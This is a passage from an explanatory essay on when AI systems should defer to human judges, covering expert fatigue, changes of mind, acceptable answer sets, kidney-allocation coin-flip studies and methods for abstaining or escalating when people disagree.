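where t is the position of the case in the expert's working session. Only the left side depends on t. The system can send an X-ray to a rested radiologist and keep an identical one when the radiologist is tired. This helps only if the expert is sometimes more accurate than the machine and sometimes less.

Mou and colleagues built two versions. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in the sequence, such as the seventh case of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases and takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right. During training, this feedback on the expert is available for every case. In use, it is available only for cases the network handed over, and only if somebody checks the answer.

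Mou and colleagues simulated the experts because no dataset contained an expert's answer to every training case over time. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they copied the accuracy curves of three real annotators. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped briefly to about 15% accuracy and recovered, which the researchers describe as consistent with a temporary lapse. For hate speech, they invented three curves, including one that fell steadily from 100% to 55%.

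| Simulated expert | Standard deferral | Separate score for each position | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: sharp deterioration | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Photographs: brief drop and recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs: late decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech: steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech: warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
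| Hate speech: improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both versions also did better on chest X-rays, although the researchers deliberately exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue in that test. When they replayed the three photograph annotators' actual answers, the history-based version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over standard deferral. The 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

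Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual pattern in advance. On the photographs, withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly, adding as much as 0.58 points during the deepest drop. The method therefore works well for its purpose of avoiding a tired or distracted expert.

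### How a revised view looks like declining accuracy

None of these tests includes a change of mind. The correct label for a case stays the same over time, and a simulated expert's chance of being right depends on when the case arrives rather than on its content.

Suppose a moderator used to allow a certain kind of insult but now thinks it should be removed. The insult appears in 20% of a group of comments that look alike to the system, and the moderator lapses on 10% of all comments. The machine was trained on the moderator's old views and matched them 85% of the time.

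| | Moderator is right | Machine is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90% | 85% | Defer |
| After, if the old view is correct | 74% | 85% | Machine answers |
| After, if the current view is correct | 90% | 71% | Defer |

The moderator matches the old labels on 90% of the unaffected comments and 10% of the others, or 74% overall. A tired moderator who made mistakes on 26% of comments would get the same score. The system would stop deferring in both cases, although the moderator with the new view is as careful as before and the machine is out of date. If the labels followed the moderator's current view, the change of mind would instead lower the machine's score and strengthen the case for deferring.

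Deferring less also hides the problem, because the system then receives fewer of the moderator's answers. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert recovers, and suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. They also recommend that experts remain able to override the machine, which would give the moderator a way to object. But on a value question, somebody still has to supply the feedback, and if another moderator marks each answer right or wrong, the system learns how often the two moderators agree.

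*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for more kinds of change. Experts come and go, their accuracy drifts, and the system learns while it is in use. It learns only whether the action it took was right, so it sometimes picks an option at random to keep learning about the others. In one version it does so 10% of the time by the thousandth case, and the options include the machine's own possible answers. Random choices are acceptable for sorting news stories, one of the paper's test tasks, but hardly for allocating kidneys.

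The researchers prove a limit on regret, the expected loss beyond that of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. Under their assumptions, total regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The limit on average regret per case is therefore a tenth as large after a million cases as after a thousand.

This guarantee still requires a label that is independent of the experts. Dang and colleagues write that "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth." Their mathematics lets the label's probabilities depend on the date, so the label could represent a shifting public standard, but someone has to supply that standard separately from the judge's answers. In their news test, one simulated expert was reliable on two categories of story at the start and on the other two at the end. A judge who changed their mind about a category of comments would look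 the same as an expert who had lost skill in it.

### What people do when they reconsider

A system could instead return to the judge and ask which answer stands. *Fallible but improvable* tested how people respond to a chance to revise their answers. In its main experiment, 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The differences between paired ratings added up to an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. Participants then rated the cases again in one of three ways: one at a time, side by side, or side by side after a prompt that showed them their earlier ratings and asked whether these were consistent.

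| Second rating | Average score before | Average score after | Average reduction | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Side by side with a prompt | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

(The reductions average each participant's own percentage change, so they differ from the change in the average scores.)

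If people's ratings only varied at random around fixed views, the average score would have stayed about the same. It fell even when people saw the cases one at a time, so they evidently changed their ratings in a consistent direction. It fell significantly more when people saw the cases side by side. The further drop with the prompt was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and the prompt didn't raise the share of pairs that people fully resolved.

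Across the three groups, participants fully resolved 46% of the pairs they had first rated differently, left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse. Some of the 46% may have become consistent by chance. Participants who openly recognized an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it in place, and others became more consistent without acknowledging any problem.

People may also need help noticing their own inconsistencies. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 participants, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people spotted inconsistency more readily in others' moral judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*). This supports having a colleague review a judge's conflicting answers, but the colleague should only point out the conflict, not decide how to resolve it.

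The reconsideration experiment was a single short session, so it doesn't show whether the revised ratings would last. People may have matched their ratings because the layout made the similarity obvious, and their ratings might differ again a week later. A developer looking for a stable view would have to repeat the exercise on another day.

### Latest, first, average or reconsidered

The simplest rule is to use the judge's latest answer. This respects the judge's right to change their mind, but it also treats every lapse as a change of mind. Suppose a judge answers A, A, B, lapses 10% of the time, and has a 5% chance of changing their view between answers. If A and B were equally likely at the start, there is only a 39% chance that the judge now holds B. If the chance of a change is 20%, this rises to 72%. The latest answer is a good guide only when changes of mind are at least about as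 common as lapses.

One more answer makes it much easier to tell a change of mind from a lapse. With the 5% chance of a change, another B would raise the probability that the judge holds B from 39% to 86%, while another A would lower it to 7%. A sensible system would ask again later after an unexpected answer, and change its prediction only if the judge repeats the new answer.

Asking again can change the answer. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) studied 607 US adults and found that they tended to judge wrongdoing less unethical after encountering the same reports of it repeatedly. A moderator who sees the same kind of abuse every day may likewise become more lenient without having found any reason to be. The moderator's latest answers would then reflect familiarity rather than a considered change of view.

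That is an argument for the first answer, which the judge gives before repetition and fatigue can affect it, but also before having had a chance to think. Participants in the reconsideration experiment initially rated most of the equivalent pairs differently, which is evidence against treating first answers as final. A rule that always keeps the first answer also prevents a judge from correcting the system. First answers are more useful as a baseline for detecting change.

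Averaging a judge's answers, or taking the most frequent one, works best when the judge's view is constant and their answers vary only because of lapses. It can misrepresent a judge whose view has changed. A judge who chose A five times and then B five times would look undecided, although they may have been sure every time. The order of the answers helps distinguish a change of mind from lapses. Five As and five Bs can occur in 252 orders, and only two of them involve a single switch, so such a clean break is unlikely to be chance. Averaging the weights a judge gives to different factors has a similar problem. If a judge first considered only years of life gained and later only time on the waiting list, the average would describe a compromise the judge never held.

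A judge's answer after reflection should be closest to their stable view, since they have had time to answer with care. But the answer can depend on how they reflect. In three experiments reported in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about reasons were more likely than people who relied on intuition to oppose acts that caused harm and support acts that prevented it. Thinking about their intuitions did not have this effect. A developer who chooses how judges reflect may therefore influence their verdicts.

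For a decision as serious as who gets a kidney, reconsideration still seems the best of these rules, provided the judge can remain undecided. The judge could see their conflicting answers side by side, say which they now accept, and explain whether the other was a slip or a view they have abandoned. Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting reasons as well as choices. The explanation would be only weak evidence, as such reports were in the study of six dilemmas. For routine moderation, where asking for reasons each time would be too slow, the most frequent recent answer is a reasonable substitute.

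### Consistent answers can still be wrong

All of these rules aim to identify what the judge thinks, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Suppose two cases are morally equivalent and only one of two possible verdicts is correct for both. A judge who gives the cases different verdicts gets exactly one right. If the judge then makes the verdicts match, both will be right or both will be wrong. If the judge settles on the correct verdict with probability p, the expected number of correct verdicts is 2p, which exceeds one only if p is greater than one half. Reconsidering may well raise p above one half, but the fall in inconsistency scores doesn't show that it does.

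Soares (2016), in *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, shows how pressure to be consistent can make an answer worse. Carol says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should be imprisoned for five years. She is then asked about a banker who steals $10 million. She first thinks of about ten years, but then remembers her earlier answer and says life. Perhaps five years was too harsh for the first theft. Soares recommends examining both answers when they conflict, rather than forcing one to fit the other.

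A judge can also give stable answers by ignoring things that matter. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, participants who relied on fewer features gave more stable answers. A judge who always chose the patient with more years to gain would give the same answer each time to any pair where those years differed, regardless of who had waited longer or had children to support.

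## Questions with more than one acceptable answer

A judge who chooses patient A for a kidney on Monday and patient B on Friday may think either choice is reasonable and name one only because they have to. The inconsistency isn't necessarily a lapse or a change of mind. No single target answer represents this judge's view, so the remaining option is to count any answer the judge regards as reasonable as correct. Together, these answers form the judge's acceptable set.

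### Reasons for not wanting to choose

A judge may be indifferent between two patients with the same age, health and family circumstances. If one patient then has a small advantage, such as an extra year of life, the judge should prefer that patient.

A small advantage doesn't settle a choice between incomparable options. Suppose patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, but B has two more children to support. A judge may have no way to weigh years against children, and another month of life for A wouldn't help the judge decide.

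Sometimes a question seems to have more than one acceptable answer because the judge lacks information. A nurse deciding whether to tell a family about a diagnosis, for example, needs to know what the patient wants. The nurse may have a firm view of what to do in either case, so both answers seem acceptable only until the patient's wishes are known. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context may resolve ambiguity, but a vague concept needs a better definition.

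Finally, a judge may have a preference but be reluctant to act on it. Someone might think a patient who has three drinks a week has a slightly better claim than one who has four, yet refuse to let a person die over one drink. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites research in moral psychology which found that people often don't want to "play god" and would prefer someone or something else to take responsibility.

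Choosing either patient is clearly acceptable only when the judge is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable. The nurse will have only one acceptable answer after learning the missing fact. The reluctant judge may accept a lottery but refuse to choose either patient directly.

### What people do when they can flip a coin

McElfresh and colleagues showed two groups of people the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of child dependents. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose one patient from each pair. The second group, of 62, could also choose to "flip a coin," and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30%).

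Neither dropping coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient reproduces the answers people give when they have to choose. Either method should work if people decline to choose only when the options are nearly equal, as researchers often assume. The less popular patient in each pair received 16.6% of the forced answers, compared with 11.3% when the coin flips are dropped and 22.7% when they are split. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the less popular patient about 29% of the time when they had to choose, so most of them leaned toward the more popular patient but preferred not to decide.

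The totals conceal large differences between pairs:

| Pair | Had to choose: more popular / less popular patient | Could flip a coin: more popular / less popular / coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 / 22 | 31 / 5 / 26 |
| 6 | 57 / 3 | 55 / 0 / 7 |
| 10 | 54 / 6 | 22 / 5 / 35 |
| 13 | 55 / 5 | 29 / 4 / 29 |

People agreed almost equally on pairs 6 and 10 when they had to choose. When they could use a coin instead, only 11% did so on pair 6, but 56% did on pair 10. Nearly all of those 56% would presumably have picked the same patient if they'd had to. So 90% of people can pick the same patient when forced to choose, even if most would rather not choose.

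In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues turned the reasons for indecision into mathematical models. In the simplest model, u measures how strong a person considers a patient's claim. Patient A gets the score u(A) − u(B), patient B gets u(B) − u(A), and the coin gets a fixed score λ. The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. If A's claim is stronger by 0.5 and λ is 1, the person chooses A 33% of the time, B 12% and the coin 55%. If the coin is unavailable and the person reconsiders until they settle on a patient, they choose A 73% of the time, the same as someone with the same leaning who never wanted a coin.

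They fitted several such models to 20 answers from each of the 106 participants who had used the coin at least once. The model above fitted best for 29 people. A model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22, and one in which they flip when neither seems deserving fitted best for 8. A model in which people flip unless one patient is better on every feature was never the best. A small neural network fitted best for another 30, but it predicted new answers poorly.

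People evidently flip coins for different reasons, but the experiment is weak evidence about any one person's reason. For a typical participant, the two leading models assigned a probability of about 43% to the actual new answers, compared with 41% for a standard choice model and 33% for guessing.

### Language models rarely choose the coin

Dickerson and colleagues offered the coin to their nine language models on 14 pairs of this kind, and the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though much less than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways of declining to choose: "Both patients deserve the kidney," "Neither patient deserves the kidney," "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information." The models still rarely declined, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

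Changing how the models answered had mixed effects. When Gemini 1.5 Pro saw each pair without a record of its earlier answers, it always chose the coin on two pairs that differed only in drinking. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin at the highest randomness setting, but much of their output at that setting was gibberish.

Further training on human answers made four open models flip the coin often, but more than 60% of their flips were on cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people flip coins on different pairs and the models weren't told whose answer they were predicting.

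*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and other recent, larger models usually put most of their probability on one of the two actions in a moral scenario, while older models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat more often divided it between them. The paper suggests that training on human preferences penalizes noncommittal answers. However, a strong tendency to pick one action doesn't show that the model would call the other unacceptable, just as it didn't for the people who judged pair 10. GPT-5.1 is also no longer among the latest models, and newer ones may behave differently.

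### How forced answers hide acceptable sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how to test rating models, which are language models that grade the outputs of other systems in place of people. Researchers usually have several people choose one rating for each output, take the majority, and count how often the model matches it. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with letting people mark every rating they consider reasonable, to find out what researchers lose by asking for only one.

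An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how a person's view turns into a forced answer. Each person has a stable set, which contains the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully. Let θ* list the share of people who have each possible stable set. Two matrices, or tables of probabilities, describe what happens next:

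- The error matrix E gives the probability that someone with a particular stable set reports each possible set on the day. For example, they may overlook an option.
- The forced-choice matrix F gives the probability that someone who would report a particular set picks each single option from it.

The shares of forced answers are then

O = F E θ*.

For two kidney patients, the possible sets are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. People who accept only one patient pick that patient. Let f be the probability that someone who accepts both picks A. If nobody lapses, E changes nothing, and the share of people who answer A is

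O_A = θ_A + f · θ_AB,

where θ_A is the share who accept only A and θ_AB is the share who accept both. With f equal to one half, two very different populations give the same answers:

| | Accept only A | Accept only B | Accept both | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% A, 40% B |
| Permissive population | 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% A, 40% B |

In the divided population, 40% of people would object to giving A the kidney, while nobody in the permissive population would. Asking more people to pick one patient would never reveal this difference. Lapses also distort the forced answers. If a fifth of the people who accept both patients overlook B, the permissive population's answers become 68% A and 32% B.

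Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even without lapses, forced answers reveal the stable sets only if people have a separate option for each possible set. With two patients, adding the option "either would be acceptable" is enough if everyone who accepts both uses it. Offering a coin flip instead is less informative because reluctant and indifferent judges may both choose it. The proof also assumes that everyone with the same set breaks ties the same way, which is doubtful if some people habitually favor the younger patient and others the parent.

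Asking the same people twice can recover some of the missing information. Nobody in the divided population would reverse their answer, but 40% of the permissive population would if those who accept both answers chose at random each time. By the same reasoning, the reversal rates of 17–20% on the controversial kidney pairs could arise without any lapses if 34–40% of participants accepted both patients. But a retest misses people who always break a tie the same way, as most of the coin-flippers on pair 10 probably would have.

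### Choosing the wrong rating model

Forced answers are particularly misleading when people and rating models break ties differently. Suppose the people and the model would all accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. If the people pick "not toxic" and the model picks "toxic," the usual test counts this as a disagreement, even though they accept the same answers.

In the published paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Rating models selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected using acceptable sets. The earlier version reported 34%, based on five models and one collection of online comments.

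People had not marked sets of acceptable answers for those comments, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic." When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method picked the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they assumed 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched people's on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. The 34% figure appears to come from this gap.

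Mistral Small's score rose from 6% when the assumed share was zero to 100% when the share was 40%, but this doesn't show that it was good at the task. The rise is what we would expect if it called every comment toxic. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of people would accept that label. If 40% of the people who didn't choose "toxic" would still accept it, a comment reaches that threshold once one person in six chooses "toxic," because 1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 1/2. The example shows that the ranking of models can depend on unrecorded acceptable sets. The published result covers more tasks and models, so it is better evidence that this matters in practice.

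### Deferral when any acceptable answer counts

The same idea extends to deferral. Let S be the set of answers that count as correct. The machine is right if its answer is in S, and so is the judge. The system should therefore defer when

P(m ∈ S | x) ≥ max_k P(k ∈ S | x),

where "∈" means "is in." The probabilities on the right can add up to more than 1, since several answers may be correct at once.

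A developer still has to decide whose acceptance counts. Suppose that nobody lapses, the machine always answers A, and the judge comes from one of the two populations above:

| An answer is correct if it is acceptable to | Divided: judge right | Divided: machine right | Permissive: judge right | Permissive: machine right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The consulted judge | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Another judge | 52% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
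| At least 50% of judges | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 30% of judges | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the permissive population, answering A is never an error, whichever standard the developer chooses. If the judge is also always right, even a tiny penalty for the judge's time is enough reason to let the machine answer. Forced answers would show an ordinary 60/40 split, so a system trained on them might defer to avoid answers that nobody would consider wrong.

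For the second standard, let p_k be the share of judges who answer k and w_k the share who accept k. The consulted judge's answer is acceptable to another judge with probability Σ p_k w_k. As with single answers, this average can't exceed the largest w_k, so the machine does at least as well as the consulted judge by giving the most widely accepted answer, unless the judges have information it lacks.

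The answer that the most judges accept may differ from the one they choose most often. Suppose 30% of judges accept only A, 20% accept only B and 50% accept both. A is then acceptable to 80% and B to 70%. If judges must choose one answer, and four-fifths of those who accept both choose B, then B gets 60% of the choices. A machine trained to predict those choices would choose B, although more judges would accept A.

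Handing over a case from the permissive population creates a problem that the error rate doesn't measure. Eight in ten judges would have to settle a question they regard as open, and what happens to the patient would depend on how they break ties. Later users of the data could then mistake that choice for a considered preference. A better handover would let the judge answer "either is acceptable" and give a reason, which the system could use to determine whether to supply a missing fact or choose at random.

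Keeping the case also has a hidden drawback. McElfresh and colleagues consistently found that people who had to choose between two patients overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who had one fewer drink a week, but that most flipped a coin when they could. Suppose a machine always chooses the lighter drinker. Each decision may be acceptable on its own, but across 100 such pairs the heavier drinkers would get no kidneys, whereas coin flips would give them about 50. The system loss is computed one case at a time, so this pattern doesn't increase it. When both patients are acceptable, the system should probably choose at random, unless somebody can defend a rule for favoring one of them. And if judges flip coins because they think nobody should make such a choice, then only a coin flip is acceptable, and any choice the machine makes without one is wrong.

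### How many people have to accept an answer?

If one judge's acceptance were enough to make an answer correct, a developer could get almost any answer counted as correct by consulting more people. Suppose an answer is so bad that each judge has only a 2% chance of calling it acceptable. With 100 independent judges, there is an 87% chance that at least one will accept it.

A minimum level of acceptance prevents this, but someone has to choose the level, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision. In the divided population, lowering it from 50% to 30% makes B correct as well as A, while raising it to 70% leaves no correct answer. The percentage of people who accept an answer also doesn't show who objects. If 70% of people would accept leaving an insult online, the other 30% may be mostly the people it targets.

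Judges can also easily abuse acceptable sets. A judge who marks every answer as acceptable can never be wrong by their own standard, and a tired judge may do this to finish sooner. Developers could guard against this with attention checks like those in the kidney study. They could also ask judges which answers they would object to, since people may mark an answer as acceptable more readily than they would defend it against a complaint.

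The objection rules out letting any single person's approval count, but it is weaker against collecting acceptable sets. If a choice must be acceptable to at least 70% of people, both patients qualify in the permissive population and neither does in the divided one. The permissive population needs only a fair way to pick between the patients, while the divided population has a real conflict, since any decision will be unacceptable to at least 40% of people. If people had been forced to choose one patient, the developer would have seen the same 60/40 split in both populations.

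## Whether human disagreement is a reason to defer

A system usually has to act without knowing why people split 60/40 on a case, and researchers have proposed opposite policies for handling such disagreement. One policy withholds the machine's answer where people disagree, because no answer is clearly right there. The other hands cases to people where they agree, because their agreement may reflect something that the machine's training target misses.

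### Withholding answers that would divide people

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether people agree. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on hate-speech labels and found that it was often highly confident about texts the annotators disagreed on. Training it on the share of annotators who chose each label helped only a little. Each text had at most five annotators, too few to show how a larger crowd would divide.

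Their method adds a separate estimate of what people think:

1. A base model, trained on majority labels, gives a probability for each label.
2. A crowd estimator predicts what share of people would choose each label.
3. The system compares the two and withholds the answer if they are too far apart.

For hate speech, the method builds a small model of each of 24 annotators who had labeled more than 2,000 texts, then combines the models' predictions. It was also tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with 100 human answers per item.

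The distance between the two estimates doesn't by itself identify divisive cases. One measure they used, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. They also tried adding the entropy of the base model's probabilities, which is highest when the model is undecided. Here is how the score works for two labels, using natural logarithms:

| Base model | Crowd | Distance | Entropy | Total |
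|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 95/5 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95/5 | 55/45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 55/45 | 55/45 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

In the third row, the model and the crowd are equally uncertain, so the distance is zero and only the entropy stops the system from answering. In the last row, people agree and the model is wrong. A high score can therefore mean either that the crowd is divided or that the model is wrong, and consulting a person is much more useful in the second case.

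On the sentence pairs, Crowd-Calibrator could answer 35.6% of the test items at 90% accuracy, compared with 8.5% for a system that relied on the model's confidence. On hate speech from the same sources as the training data, the two were almost equal, at 69.8% and 69.3%. Crowd-Calibrator did better on three unfamiliar hate-speech collections, although the best choice of annotators to model differed between them. In all these results, an answer counted as correct if it matched the recorded label, so they don't show that anyone would have handled the withheld cases better.

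Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, went further and guaranteed a chosen rate of agreement with people. They studied rating models that pick the better of two texts. To estimate a model's confidence, they ran it up to five times, each time showing it a few past choices by a different annotator so that it would imitate that person. The estimate is lower when the imitations disagree. On one benchmark, this method cut the average gap between GPT-4's estimated confidence and its agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095.

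They then used about 500 human-labeled examples to decide how confident the model must be before it answers. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it as long as a statistical upper limit on the disagreement rate stayed acceptable. If 200 examples pass a threshold and the model disagrees with people on 12 of them, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%. That threshold is strict enough for a developer who wants at least 90% agreement. The guarantee holds with only 90% probability because the examples could be unrepresentative.

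When a cheap model's confidence is too low, the system tries a stronger one, and it withholds the answer if no model's confidence is high enough. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the system answered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. On chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it answered every case. With a target of 85%, the system answered 63.2% of them and met the target in 91.0% of trials.

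People disagreed more about the withheld conversations. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human answers for each conversation, and the majority answer received an average of 81.5% of the votes on withheld conversations and 90.2% on the rest. But three people answering by coin toss would produce an average majority of 75%. If every conversation had three annotators, a randomly chosen pair of them would agree on only about 63% of the withheld conversations, compared with 80% of the others.

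### Abstaining and handing over are different acts

Like Chow's rule, neither system passes the withheld cases to a person or specifies who should decide them. A single person would be a weak fallback on a divisive question, because one person often misses the majority's answer. On the withheld conversations, two people would agree about 63% of the time, well below the 85% or 90% that a developer might require of the machine.

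Abstaining when people disagree is enough only where doing nothing is acceptable. A developer can leave a comparison between two texts ungraded, and a chatbot can explain both sides of a moral question without giving a verdict. But a moderation system that declines to judge a comment leaves it online, which some moderators would have chosen and others would have opposed. If nobody chooses between two kidney patients, the organ goes to waste. In cases like these, the developer still has to choose who or what decides.

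### Handing over the cases on which people agree

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers decide which calls need an investigation, with the help of a model that predicts whether authorities will remove the child from home. The workers have to judge something broader, whether the child is at risk. A family may need urgent help even if the child can stay at home, so a model that predicts removals perfectly could still give such a call a low priority.

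Only one worker assessed each call, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement directly and instead inferred it in two steps. They first trained a model to predict the workers' decisions from the records and picked out the calls where it predicted one decision with at least 95% probability. Such predictability would mean that different workers treat similar calls alike if calls were assigned at random, but workers on different shifts receive different calls. If one night worker handled almost every call of a certain kind, a confident prediction might reflect only that worker's habits.

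The next step was therefore to calculate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. A call stayed in the agreement set if no worker had an appreciable influence on the prediction, or if several workers did and mostly pushed it in the same direction. The method doesn't identify disagreement, since decisions may be hard to predict only because the model is poor.

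De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed three ways to use the agreement set:

- **Deferral:** hand over the calls in the set and train the machine only on the others.
- **Hybrid:** use a model of the workers' decisions for calls in the set and a model of the recorded outcome for the rest.
- **Relabeling:** train one model, using the workers' decisions as labels inside the set and the recorded outcomes outside it.

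De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't score the deferral version separately, because it should perform almost the same as the hybrid. Inside the set, a model can predict the worker's decision about 95% of the time, so it is hard to see why the system should use the worker's time on the call. They suggest one reason, that workers might treat a matching recommendation as independent confirmation of their own view. The usual reason for deferring, that the person has information the model lacks, is mostly absent here, because the records alone wouldn't have predicted decisions so well if those decisions had often depended on what a caller said. The gain comes from replacing a poor target, which a developer can do by relabeling.

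The hotline data support this. The researchers used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model, and tested the models on two outcomes that none of them had been trained on: whether an investigator found the caller's claims justified, and whether the family was offered services. The model trained on removals often failed to prioritize families with these outcomes. Relabeling ranked them considerably better, still predicted removals well, and also did better than the hybrid. The earlier deferral method by Madras and colleagues predicted removals about as well as relabeling but did significantly worse on the other two outcomes, because it treats removal as the correct answer for both machine and worker.

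All this assumes that agreement is a sign of being right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that it's impossible to tell from past decisions alone whether they do. They showed the risk using real emergency-room records and simulated experts who chose which patients to prioritize. The score below is the probability that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't.

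| Simulated experts | Recorded outcome only | Relabeling | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on most patients, random on the rest | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The method resisted the 80% bias because the experts' decisions weren't uniform enough to enter the agreement set. When the bias was universal, the method treated it as expertise. On the hotline, calls involving a Black child made up 50.0% of the top-scoring quarter after relabeling, compared with 48.8% for the model trained on removals and 40.5% of all calls. The small difference between the two models suggests that relabeling added little racial bias, but the workers' decisions and the recorded removals may already have been biased.

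Value questions are more prone to this problem because they often have no outcomes, such as the investigators' findings, to check judgments against. Without such outcomes, the method would count a shared prejudice as expertise, as the test for private knowledge would.

### What one person's answer is worth

Disagreement also differs from the value of asking someone. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, considered a machine that scores several aspects of a case, with a budget for asking people about only a few of them. Under a linear model, the value of asking about one aspect is

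value = β² · Var(H⊥).

H⊥ is the part of the person's score that the machine's scores can't predict. Var(H⊥) measures how much H⊥ varies from case to case, and β measures how strongly H⊥ predicts the final target. Asking the person is worthwhile only if the machine's scores leave the person's score uncertain and the uncertain part helps predict the target.

Suppose the machine always scores clarity 0.2 points higher than people do. Subtracting 0.2 recovers the human score exactly, so asking a person adds no information, even though the two scores differ on every paper. Now suppose the machine gives every paper 0.7 while people's scores range evenly from 0.4 to 1.0. The average gap is smaller, at 0.15, but asking may help a lot because the machine's scores don't distinguish clear papers from unclear ones.

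Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects. They predicted the average reviewer rating with an error of 0.475 points using GPT-5-mini's scores and human judgments on three aspects selected with the rule. The error was 0.481 with human judgments on all ten aspects and no machine scores. Picking the two aspects on which machine and human would probably disagree most gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than using the rule. These results are probably optimistic because a language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews.

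Those tests concern disagreement between a machine and a person, but the formula also applies when people disagree with one another. Suppose the target is the majority's answer to a two-answer question, and the machine assigns each answer a probability of 0.5 of being the majority's. The majority is 95% of people on one question and 55% on another. For both questions, the machine also assigns a probability of 0.5 to each answer from the next person asked, so Var(H⊥) is 0.25.

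| Size of the majority | Chance that one person's answer is the majority's | β | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.9 | 0.2025 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.1 | 0.0025 |

One person's answer is 81 times as valuable on the question where people agree. If the target were the consulted person's own answer, β would be 1 and asking would be worth 0.25 on both questions. Disagreement makes a person's answer harder to predict, but its usefulness depends on the target.

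The formula can miss subjects that reviewers rarely discuss, which matters for value questions. Only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human signal barely varied and the rule never selected ethics for human evaluation. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that a person will always evaluate certain subjects, rather than concluding that ethics is unimportant. They found that doing this for ethics added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy.

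The results also favor combining a person's answer with the machine's over replacing the machine's answer. A single reviewer's judgments on all ten aspects predicted the average rating with an error of 0.685 to 0.718. Machine scores combined with just two of the same reviewer's judgments did better in every comparison, with errors of 0.632 to 0.708.

### Can models tell how divided people are?

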